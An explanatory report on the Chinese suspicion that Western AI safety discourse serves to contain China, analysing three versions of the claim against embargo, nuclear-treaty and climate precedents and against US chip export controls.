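# Chinese suspicion that Western AI safety discourse serves to contain China

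## What the suspicion claims and who voices it

Chinese ministries, newspapers and scholars often say that Western talk of artificial intelligence (AI) safety, together with the export controls and international rules that go with it, works to hold back China's development. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), an April newspaper article about American complaints against Chinese AI companies, gives a mild version of this view. In it Xiao Qian, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the key question about AI is not only how to govern its risks, "but how to prevent security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion".

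In this report, "the containment reading" means the suspicion that Western AI safety discourse serves to contain China. Containment was the American strategy of keeping Soviet power from spreading during the Cold War. Chinese writers use the word (*ezhi*) for any foreign effort to keep China from rising as far as it otherwise would.

The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers in both countries worry that such systems could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks on a large scale, and that a sufficiently capable system might escape human control. These risks are usually called "catastrophic". Developers need many advanced chips to train frontier models, so a state that can withhold chips can limit how capable a rival's models become. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University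 in Shanghai, describes American policy this way in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She says the first Trump administration asked mainly who might obtain a given technology, while the Biden administration asked what limits capability and looked for control points in chip design, fabrication, software tools and high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Sheehan notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). It covers concerns ranging from runaway AI to political censorship. The *anquan* standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. A Chinese reader can therefore see the same word used for American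 "AI safety" and American "national security". China's standing official complaint against Washington also contains the word. The complaint is of *fan anquanhua*, or over-securitisation, meaning that Americans relabel ordinary economic or technical matters as national security threats.

### Three forms of the claim

People hold different versions of the containment reading, and it helps to separate three. The names for them are this reference's own, and a Chinese writer may well move from one version to another within an article.

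The strongest claim is that the risk is a pretext, invented or inflated to restrain China. The Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's People's Daily, came close to saying this in September 2026, when American lab leaders were calling for slower development. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the tabloid's editorial said the safety argument hid an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Yet the same editorial warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. That warning makes sense only if the danger is real, so even this editorial alleges a hidden agenda behind a danger it partly accepts.

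The selective-use claim is that AI risk is real, but Washington invokes it where that hurts China and ignores it where it would bind the United States. One example is *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The article complains that Washington cites "national security" to keep its most advanced models from foreigners. It contrasts this with a press report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, a model from the American lab Anthropic, in offensive cyber missions, and another that the American military was using a version of xAI's Grok to support lethal operations. It also calls on the United States and China to manage AI's security risks jointly, which implies that those risks are real.

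The lock-in claim is that the proposed remedy would freeze the present technological ranking, whatever anyone intends. Xiao comes close to this claim in her April article. She writes that if standards, regulations and capability controls continue to serve mainly to raise barriers, leading systems will consolidate their advantages while everyone else faces growing technological and institutional constraints. Her wording hints at motive, but her forecast does not depend on it. She expects developing countries, not only China, to lose strategic options in this way.

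### The shared argument

Roughly the same reasoning lies behind all three:

1. Washington openly seeks a lasting lead over China in AI.
2. The measures that Americans propose or defend in the name of safety fall mainly on whoever is behind.
3. The people who propose them do not accept comparable limits on themselves.
4. So the safety framing functions as containment.

American leaders state premise 1 openly. President Trump said in September 2026 that America led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", NDTV reports. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Cai finds that three successive administrations treated China as the most important strategic competitor in AI. But a government can want to lead in AI and also fear it,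 so this premise alone shows little about whether the fear is sincere.

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the measure. It fits chip controls, which apply to China by design. In The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power. The premise fits much less well with a rule that every developer must test its most capable models before release, because the rule would affect the leader first. A worldwide ceiling on capability would also bind the leader first, and would let the follower catch up. A simultaneous halt would preserve the gap that existed when it began, which is why the order of steps matters so much to Chinese critics. ABC Color's *Medio oficial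 chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times editorial described the American plan as strangling Chinese development, widening the gap, and only then negotiating a slowdown with Beijing.

The record on premise 3 is mixed. MacCarthy writes that the United States has set up a de facto licensing regime for its own models. Science and Technology Daily itself mentions that OpenAI reportedly released its GPT-5.6 model under government oversight, to approved "trusted partners" only. The newspaper takes this as America shutting out the world, but such a launch also loses customers for an American company. A Chinese sceptic could fairly reply that limits on who may use a model do not limit how fast the company builds the next one.

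The word "functions" in the conclusion covers both purpose and effect, and the three claims differ on which they mean. The pretext claim is about purpose, so it requires something not on the list, which is that the people who warn of catastrophe do not believe what they say, or say more than they believe. Warnings from people with no interest in restraining China count against this claim, and many such warnings come from China itself. Sheehan describes a 2021 paper by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, and his coauthors. The paper argued that if an AI system began to improve itself far beyond human ability, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Such warnings make it very hard to defend the claim that the danger was invented. The claim that it was inflated is harder to refute, because it depends on degree and on what other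 people privately believe. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese observers often misjudge those beliefs. She argues that political analysts in Beijing explain American behaviour by balance sheets and polls, and so miss how wholeheartedly many Americans believe what they say about AI.

The selective-use claim rests on premise 3. Binding American limits on American military use, or on the pace of American development, would weaken it, and so would evidence that the cases being compared differ. One such comparison concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a think tank at Fudan, argues that Americans apply a double standard, because researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained models on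 material from OpenAI's GPT systems, yet Americans call it theft when Chinese companies do the same. The precedent is real, but Anthropic also complains that Chinese labs used many fraudulent accounts to get the outputs, which the comparison does not address.

The lock-in claim requires only premise 2 and the fact that the United States is ahead, so American sincerity does not rebut it. Equal American restraint may not rebut it either, because if both countries stop at the same moment, the gap between them remains. A remedy whose terms let China catch up would count against the claim, as would evidence that the ranking shifts whatever the rules. Cai offers some evidence of the second kind. She says years of chip restrictions have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, though she grants that they still trail the best American systems and that outside pressure could yet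 entrench the gap.

### Two views that people confuse with it

Suspecting that Western AI safety discourse serves to contain China does not require disbelief in catastrophic risk. Some Chinese do disbelieve in it, and Zhang found users of Chinese online forums dismissing Anthropic's warnings as stale alarmism. But Xiao, the clearest counterexample, takes the risk seriously. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), she writes that China and the United States share a duty not to become joint contributors to "systemic, or even existential, risk". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from her research centre, Xiao, Sun and colleagues discuss loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as dangers that neither country can handle alone. In her own essay there, Xiao also objects to viewing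 every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment". She fears the risk, but she also suspects that the proposed remedies would lock in the countries' current ranking.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, treats containment as part of the danger. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stayed at odds and turned advanced AI on each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She writes that American efforts to block Chinese technology have since damaged the atmosphere for cooperation. She counts geopolitical interference as a third level of AI safety concern, after the risks of present applications and those of future systems.

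The Chinese government's conduct supports the same conclusion. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Commerce Ministry unveiled a draft export ban in October 2026 on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. They also report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had been releasing models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" Chinese language models. It resembles the American controls that have drawn complaints, and a defender of the selective-use claim would have to explain the difference.

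The other related view is that safety talk serves the labs' commercial interests. Chinese critics often make this charge together with the containment charge. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao says that Anthropic wants to protect its competitive advantage against cheap Chinese open-source models, and Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, says that portraying AI as dangerous raises an AI company's valuation. But the commercial charge would still apply if China had no AI industry. The losers would then be American start-ups and open-source developers, and some American investors make this complaint. A government could also want to contain China even if doing so reduced its own companies' sales.

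### Who says it, and how much it weighs

The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry speak for the state, and they usually respond to particular US measures by accusing Washington of over-securitisation. When the United States told its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, the Commerce Ministry dismissed the "so-called national security concerns" behind the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said of a new chip rule that the American side "keeps overstretching the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. By December the Commerce Ministry was calling American limits on remote access to overseas computing power an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global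 Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

These statements dispute the American security grounds for particular restrictions, but none denies that advanced AI is dangerous. The October statement also urged Washington to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, both accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder other countries' innovation and warned that foreign AI could find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure, The Korea Times reports.

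Party and state media express a wider range of views. Xinhua, the state news agency, largely repeats what ministries say. People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) accuses American institutions, companies and politicians of fabricating narratives about Chinese AI and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. The Global Times is blunter still. One of its editorials attacked an American essay, but when the Foreign Ministry was asked about the same essay, it said only that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. A Global Times editorial is better evidence of what the authorities will tolerate or encourage than of what their negotiators will say.

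University think tanks matter because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, Sheehan explains, whereas company executives dominate the American debate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) links several of these figures to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China describes as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They include Fu; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. Scholars also conduct much of the dialogue with Americans. Xiao's centre at Tsinghua has held 14 rounds of unofficial, or Track 2, talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. When people in this group make the lock-in claim, they are often describing an objection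 that American negotiators will face.

Companies say little officially about containment. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation. The anger comes from employees, and technology media spread it. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on his personal blog that he dreaded a future in which a few companies kept the best AI for a tiny minority, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Zhang reports that the technology outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and that most online comments supported him. Comments on a viral post are poor evidence of how common the view is, however. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him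 to take it down.

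## Embargoes and arms control treaties in Chinese memory

Foreign governments restricted technology sales to the People's Republic of China almost from its founding in 1949. Many of the arguments that Chinese critics make about AI took shape in earlier disputes over technology denial (withholding equipment, knowledge or components from a rival state) and over nuclear treaties that Beijing saw as protecting the countries that already had the weapons.

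### Technology denial

In 1949 the United States and its West European allies agreed to set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods out of Communist countries. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950, the United States stopped nearly all its trade with China. In 1952 the allies created a separate committee for China, whose list barred some 200 kinds of goods that they would still sell to the Soviet Union.

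In August 1949, before the embargo began, Mao Zedong wrote an essay inviting the Americans to blockade China for eight or ten years, by which time, he said, the country would have solved all its problems. Chinese commentators have revived the line in the dispute over chips. China got round part of the embargo by buying through the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the stricter China list in 1957 and most other allies followed, but the United States kept its own trade embargo until 1971.

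Chinese accounts usually draw Mao's lesson, that a blockade forces the country to build for itself. But CoCom's later history supports the view that the controls served to contain China better than Mao's boast does. In the 1980s Washington wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow, and the allies relaxed the rules for China. They stopped relaxing them after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The computers and machine tools on the list were the same as before, but China's standing with the West had changed. A defender of CoCom would answer that how dangerous a computer is depends on who owns it.

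Western writers disagree about whether the embargo worked. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* credits export controls with a critical role in defeating the Soviet bloc, but grants that this was easier because the Soviet and Chinese economies had largely isolated themselves by choice. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect, and that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. They think today's controls on China leak in a similar way.

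The Soviet Union, China's Communist ally, also withheld technology. In October 1957 it promised to help China build an atomic bomb and to hand over a sample weapon. In a letter of June 1959 it said it would not deliver the sample for the time being, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. The next summer it recalled nearly 1,400 experts from China, leaving many projects unfinished. Chinese scientists code-named the bomb programme 596, after the year and month of the letter, and exploded their first device in October 1964.

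Chinese retellings treat the Soviet Union's decision to withhold technology as a lesson in the folly of depending on anyone. Arms control was the stated reason for that decision, so the episode resembles the AI dispute more closely than CoCom does. It doesn't show what China could have done alone, however, because the Soviets had given substantial help before the break.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Russia joined, but China has never been a member. Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom because it names no target country and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Chinese commentators still commonly describe it as a Cold War leftover that keeps advanced equipment from China. Beijing opened a dialogue with the group in 2004 and later took its complaint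 to the United Nations. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that expressed concern about undue restrictions on peaceful exports to developing countries.

Chinese commentators like to cite space as proof that exclusion backfires. In 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. China had no part in the International Space Station and built its own, Tiangong, which it finished assembling in 2022. But China's leaders approved the plan that led to Tiangong in 1992, nineteen years before the amendment, so they might well have built it anyway. When a Chinese probe brought back samples from the far side of the moon in 2024, a senior official of China's space agency told reporters that the amendment remained the root obstacle to cooperation.

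### Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a telecommunications company in Shenzhen, on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. A year later the department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. American officials said Huawei had broken sanctions on Iran and that Beijing could use the company's networks for spying. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said Washington was abusing state power to suppress a Chinese company.

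President Trump gave the Chinese side its best evidence. In December 2018, after Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request, he said he might intervene in her case if it helped to win a trade deal. The following May, days after the listing, he called Huawei very dangerous and added that a trade deal might include it. Outsiders will naturally wonder how seriously a government takes a danger it offers to trade away. The accusations did have some basis, since in 2021 Meng accepted a statement of facts that said she had made untrue statements to a bank about Huawei's business in Iran.

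According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, ever-tighter controls had effectively cut Huawei off from 5G technology until it returned to the 5G smartphone business in August 2023 with the Mate60 Pro. Chinese readers saw the phone as proof that sanctions fail, although Huawei had taken years to get back into a business in which it had once been a world leader.

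American officials have since used similar measures against AI itself. In 2025 the Trump administration blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that had helped bring Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss catastrophic risk. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on those risks. That May, the Commerce Department issued guidance restricting the use of Huawei's AI chips. A China Academy commentary, reposted by csloh (2025) in *The China Academy a repost*, called this the most straightforward restriction ever placed on Chinese-made AI chips and noted that the phrase "advanced PRC IC" had replaced the more abstract wording of earlier rules.

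Chinese policy analysts have drawn advice from this history. In *美国关键和新兴技术出口管制政策走向研判与对策研究* ("The direction of US export controls on critical and emerging technologies, and how to respond"), Han Wenyan and Xiong Yonglan (2024) studied CSIS's recommendations for improving US export controls. They concluded that China needs more domestic innovation, early warning of new controls, and international cooperation.

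Beijing has also learned that it can impose such restrictions on others. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how China used its export controls to create a chokepoint in critical minerals. China used this chokepoint to respond to American controls and tariffs, and to punish Japan for statements about a possible conflict over Taiwan. The Japanese case is hard to reconcile with the claim that China objects to technology denial in principle.

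The belief that blockades backfire also rests on selected cases. The usual examples are the bomb, the space station and the Huawei phone. They don't include the most advanced chipmaking machines or jet engines, and China's C919 airliner still flies on Western engines. China also grew faster after 1978, when it gained access to foreign technology and markets, than during the decades of embargo. Chinese leaders can reasonably conclude that their country can survive being denied technology, but the record does not show that denial is harmless. If it were, they would have much less reason to complain of containment.

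### The nuclear treaties

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the signatories could continue testing underground. They had already carried out hundreds of tests, while China had carried out none. A few days before the signing, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to consolidate a nuclear monopoly, and proposed that all countries destroy all their nuclear weapons instead.

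Declassified American records bear out part of the Chinese suspicion that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was aimed at China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development, possibly through Soviet or American action. Khrushchev did not take up the idea. The treaty also had a sincere safety purpose, since fallout from atmospheric tests endangered health and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the year before. But Kennedy, at least, also hoped it would help restrain China. There is hardly a better precedent for reading AI safety as containment, though it is a precedent for mixed motives rather than a pretext. China never joined the treaty. It tested in the atmosphere until 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would not do so again.

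Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Beijing denounced the treaty as a plot by the two superpowers to keep their monopoly. China and France both declined to join, as *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes (Asterisk; extract in Bunk).

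The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were rather favorable to China. The treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which China had done. When China acceded in March 1992, it joined as one of five states that could legally keep their nuclear weapons. Chinese diplomats now call the treaty the cornerstone of non-proliferation. Their remaining complaint is that the countries with the largest arsenals have not done enough to disarm.

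China still uses that complaint to turn down limits on itself. Washington has asked it to join three-way arms talks, and Beijing replies that the United States and Russia must cut first. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites American worry about China's nuclear build-up as one reason the last US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference also ended without an agreed document. The centre now counts China among three nuclear "peers", which makes it harder to argue that China is the small latecomer.

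The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty banned all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, the Soviet Union about 700 and China 45, so stopping at the same time left China with far less data for improving its weapons. During the negotiations, China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions but later dropped the request. It held its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty in September, on the first day it could. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

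China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even though it preserved China's lag in nuclear weapons. China had finished a series of tests first, and it could expect the other four recognised nuclear powers to stop testing too. This counts against the idea that Beijing will refuse any agreement that leaves it behind. But a halt to AI development would be harder for China to accept. A country with a few dozen modern warheads can deter an attack, while nobody knows whether AI has a comparable point where being behind stops mattering.

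### The climate precedent

Chinese diplomats prefer the model of unequal duties in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which says that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases and could best afford to cut them, so they were to act first and help poorer countries with money and technology. China defended this principle in every major negotiation that followed. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had binding targets.

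The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the climate convention both divide states into classes. The treaty gives extra rights to countries that built nuclear weapons early, while the convention gives extra duties to countries that industrialised early. China has been in the favoured class under both, as a recognised nuclear power and as a developing country.

Applying the climate principle to AI would mean that the United States slows down first, or that other countries get technology in return for restraint. This argument appears in neither of the two Chinese studies of AI and arms control discussed below, so the link from climate to AI is an inference, though an easy one. The climate record also shows how Americans might react. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that bound rich countries without setting commitments for developing ones in the same period,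 and the United States never ratified Kyoto. China later became the largest emitter. It accepted the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own target, while still insisting that developed countries owe more.

### Why China changed its mind

Scholars disagree about why China moved from denouncing arms control treaties to joining them. The terms of the debate come from *Learning versus Adaptation*, a 1996 article by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Learning is a change in leaders' basic beliefs about security, such as coming to think that one's own weapons can make one less safe, while adaptation is a change of tactics to suit new circumstances, with the old beliefs intact. Johnston found the evidence from the 1980s and early 1990s more consistent with adaptation. In his 2008 book *Social States*, he gave more weight to reputation, arguing that China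 accepted the 1996 test ban, which somewhat limited its weapons programme, partly because it did not want to be blamed for wrecking the treaty. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros attributes much of the tightening of China's non-proliferation policies to American pressure and inducements.

Self-interest is the simplest explanation for China's treaty decisions, and the dates support it. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 28 years after its first nuclear test and signed the test ban two months after its last. But self-interest could explain almost any decision. China also ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which requires every member to give up the weapons and admit inspectors, and gives none of them special status. China may have accepted these terms because chemical weapons were of little use to a nuclear power, or because Beijing finds equal rules easier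 to accept.

If self-interest explains China's record on nuclear arms control, China will accept serious limits on frontier AI models only when its own models are level with or ahead of its rivals'. If reputation matters, it might accept them sooner, provided that most developing countries want the agreement and would notice a refusal. If some learning took place, years of talks between scientists can change what Beijing wants as well as what it will sign. The nuclear record fits a mixture of these explanations, but it is too small to show how much each contributed.

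### From the precedents to AI

Few Chinese attacks on American AI proposals name a treaty. The Global Times editorial against the slowdown plan of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the phrase "Cold War script". But as summarised in HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, it compared the plan only with Pax Silica, a current American technology initiative that excludes China. China Daily wrote that the American labs' coordination resembled "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper did not mention the nuclear club, though the phrase may recall it. In Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua also makes no historical comparison. He says that no company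 will slow down and that each wants the others to stop while it continues.

Li Yuhua is an exception. In 虎嗅网's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) ("Behind the hidden war over America's AI slowdown, another Hongmen banquet for China"), Li discusses Amodei's comparison of a speed limit on frontier AI to the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The banquet in the title was a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. In Li's reading, China must either join a slowdown on American terms or be told it has refused its share of responsibility for AI safety. Li worries that if a joint slowdown were verified through model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside inspectors, existing American industry standards could become the template for international rules and directly limit how far China could catch up.

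This argument adds a mechanism to the lock-in claim, and the worry about standards is reasonable, but the arms talks illustrate it poorly. They began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was nearing parity with the United States in long-range missiles, and the 1972 agreement let Moscow keep more launchers than Washington. If anything, the talks suggest that the leading country will negotiate seriously once its rival has nearly caught up.

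Some Chinese scholars see arms control as a source of useful methods. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("International security challenges and governance of AI"), Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues (2023) survey proposals to borrow from nuclear arms control, ban autonomous weapons and have researchers regulate themselves. They note that the Americans and Soviets took many years to build trust, channels for dialogue and shared rules, and they expect no single approach to dominate soon. They also suggest that Beijing and Washington could agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

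### The Chinese critique of the nuclear analogy

In the fullest Chinese argument about these precedents, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology altogether. They are replying to people who want to govern AI as the world governs nuclear technology. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the strategists Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, and the UN secretary-general António Guterres, who in 2023 called for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

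Su and Jia think the comparison between AI and the bomb starts from a weak likeness. The two are alike mainly in standing out from the other technologies of their time, which doesn't mean they have anything else in common. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a narrow range of uses, while AI develops through open-source work and gets its value from spreading into every industry. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know who has the material, which Su and Jia call a problem of unequal information. With AI, they say, regulators and developers are equally ignorant, because nobody can predict which dangers will appear or where.

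Su and Jia call their other objection the Cold War error. They argue that the Soviet and American economies were barely connected, whereas China and the United States depend on each other, and many other countries now matter. Their example of the error is the AI Diffusion rule, a US export control framework from January 2025, which they describe as bloc-style arms control that tried to build a technological blockade. They predict that such pressure will speed up the development of Chinese substitutes.

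They directly compare AI controls with the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once, when discussing how countries might react. Talk of controlling AI's spread, they write, easily calls to mind the treaty's limits on nuclear tests by latecomers, and so gives countries a reason to race ahead before rules take shape. On this account, Chinese memory could both colour how people read a proposal and make them speed up in anticipation of it. They offer no evidence that any government has reasoned this way, but China's rush to finish its nuclear tests in 1996 suggests the idea is plausible.

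Su and Jia distinguish people who sincerely believe in the analogy from people who choose it to advance a policy, and they put American hawks in the second group. They believe the analogy has exaggerated AI's risks and frightened the public. This view is close to the milder half of the pretext claim, that the danger is inflated, but they attribute much of the exaggeration to honest error.

Several American writers have reached similar conclusions about the nuclear analogy without sharing the suspicion. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the analogy inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Su and Jia describe Horowitz as one of the scholars prone to the comparison because of their background in nuclear studies. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*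 attacks the writer Sebastian Mallaby's proposal for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the original treaty. Under Mallaby's proposal, Washington would negotiate safety principles with China, which would make China one of the rule-makers.

The critique is weakest on computing power. Su and Jia say that AI has a fairly low technical threshold and that governments cannot easily control it by traditional means such as export controls, whereas bomb-makers need scarce uranium or plutonium. That is true of many AI systems but much less so of frontier models, which need chips that only a few factories can make. Su and Jia themselves observe that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. If frontier AI spreads too easily for anyone to control, American controls will fail and China has little reason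 to fear a permanent second place. If the chips are a real bottleneck, that fear is well founded, but so is part of the nuclear comparison that Su and Jia reject.

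## US chip export controls and their security justification

Since October 2022, the United States has treated chips as a bottleneck, restricting which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, then which they can make, and most recently which they can rent abroad.

American officials and their supporters have given three reasons for the chip controls, which are easy to confuse. Some say the controls deny China's armed forces and security services chips for weapons and surveillance. Some say they preserve America's lead in AI, including in civilian uses. Others say they reduce catastrophic risk, either by keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them or by giving developers more time to make the models safe. Only controls with this last purpose are AI safety measures. Nobody is using AI safety as cover for controls meant to restrict China's military or preserve America's lead, whether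 or not those controls are good policy.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that exporters may not ship to certain countries without a licence. For AI chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have generally needed a licence to ship data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China.

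The bureau reviews applications either under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse, or under "case-by-case review", which means it weighs each sale. By switching between them, it can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods. The separate Entity List, which the bureau used against Huawei in 2019, restricts sales to named companies.

The controls also cover foreign goods made with American technology. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, points out that all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, wherever they are made. A Taiwanese company may therefore need Washington's permission to sell chips to a Chinese company. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction".

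### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Three weeks before the first major chip export rules, President Biden's national security adviser explained the reasoning behind them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also noted that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in its military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be a new way to impose costs on adversaries. He did not mention AI accidents or losing control of AI.

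In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "transformational". The change was partly one of degree, since the US had already wanted an advantage but until 2022 had accepted a limited one. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the earlier policy as withholding chips that had military uses or whose sale would weaken America's advantage in commercial technologies with military applications.

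*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau's announcement of 7 October, emphasised military uses of advanced chips and did not mention catastrophic AI risk. It said China used the chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his aim was to keep technology with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services.

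The rules, however, applied to advanced chips for any buyer in China, not just the military, and to tools for any factory in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or comparably advanced memory. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would consider those for foreign-owned factories case by case. American officials justify this breadth by pointing to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of having civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. They argue that if any company may pass chips to the army, restricting sales only to the army is useless. But the same argument would justify withholding almost anything useful from almost anyone in China.

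Some American analysts described the aim of the controls much as Chinese critics do. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* says they were intended to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's ability to develop the technology. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, called the controls a policy of actively strangling large parts of the Chinese technology industry.

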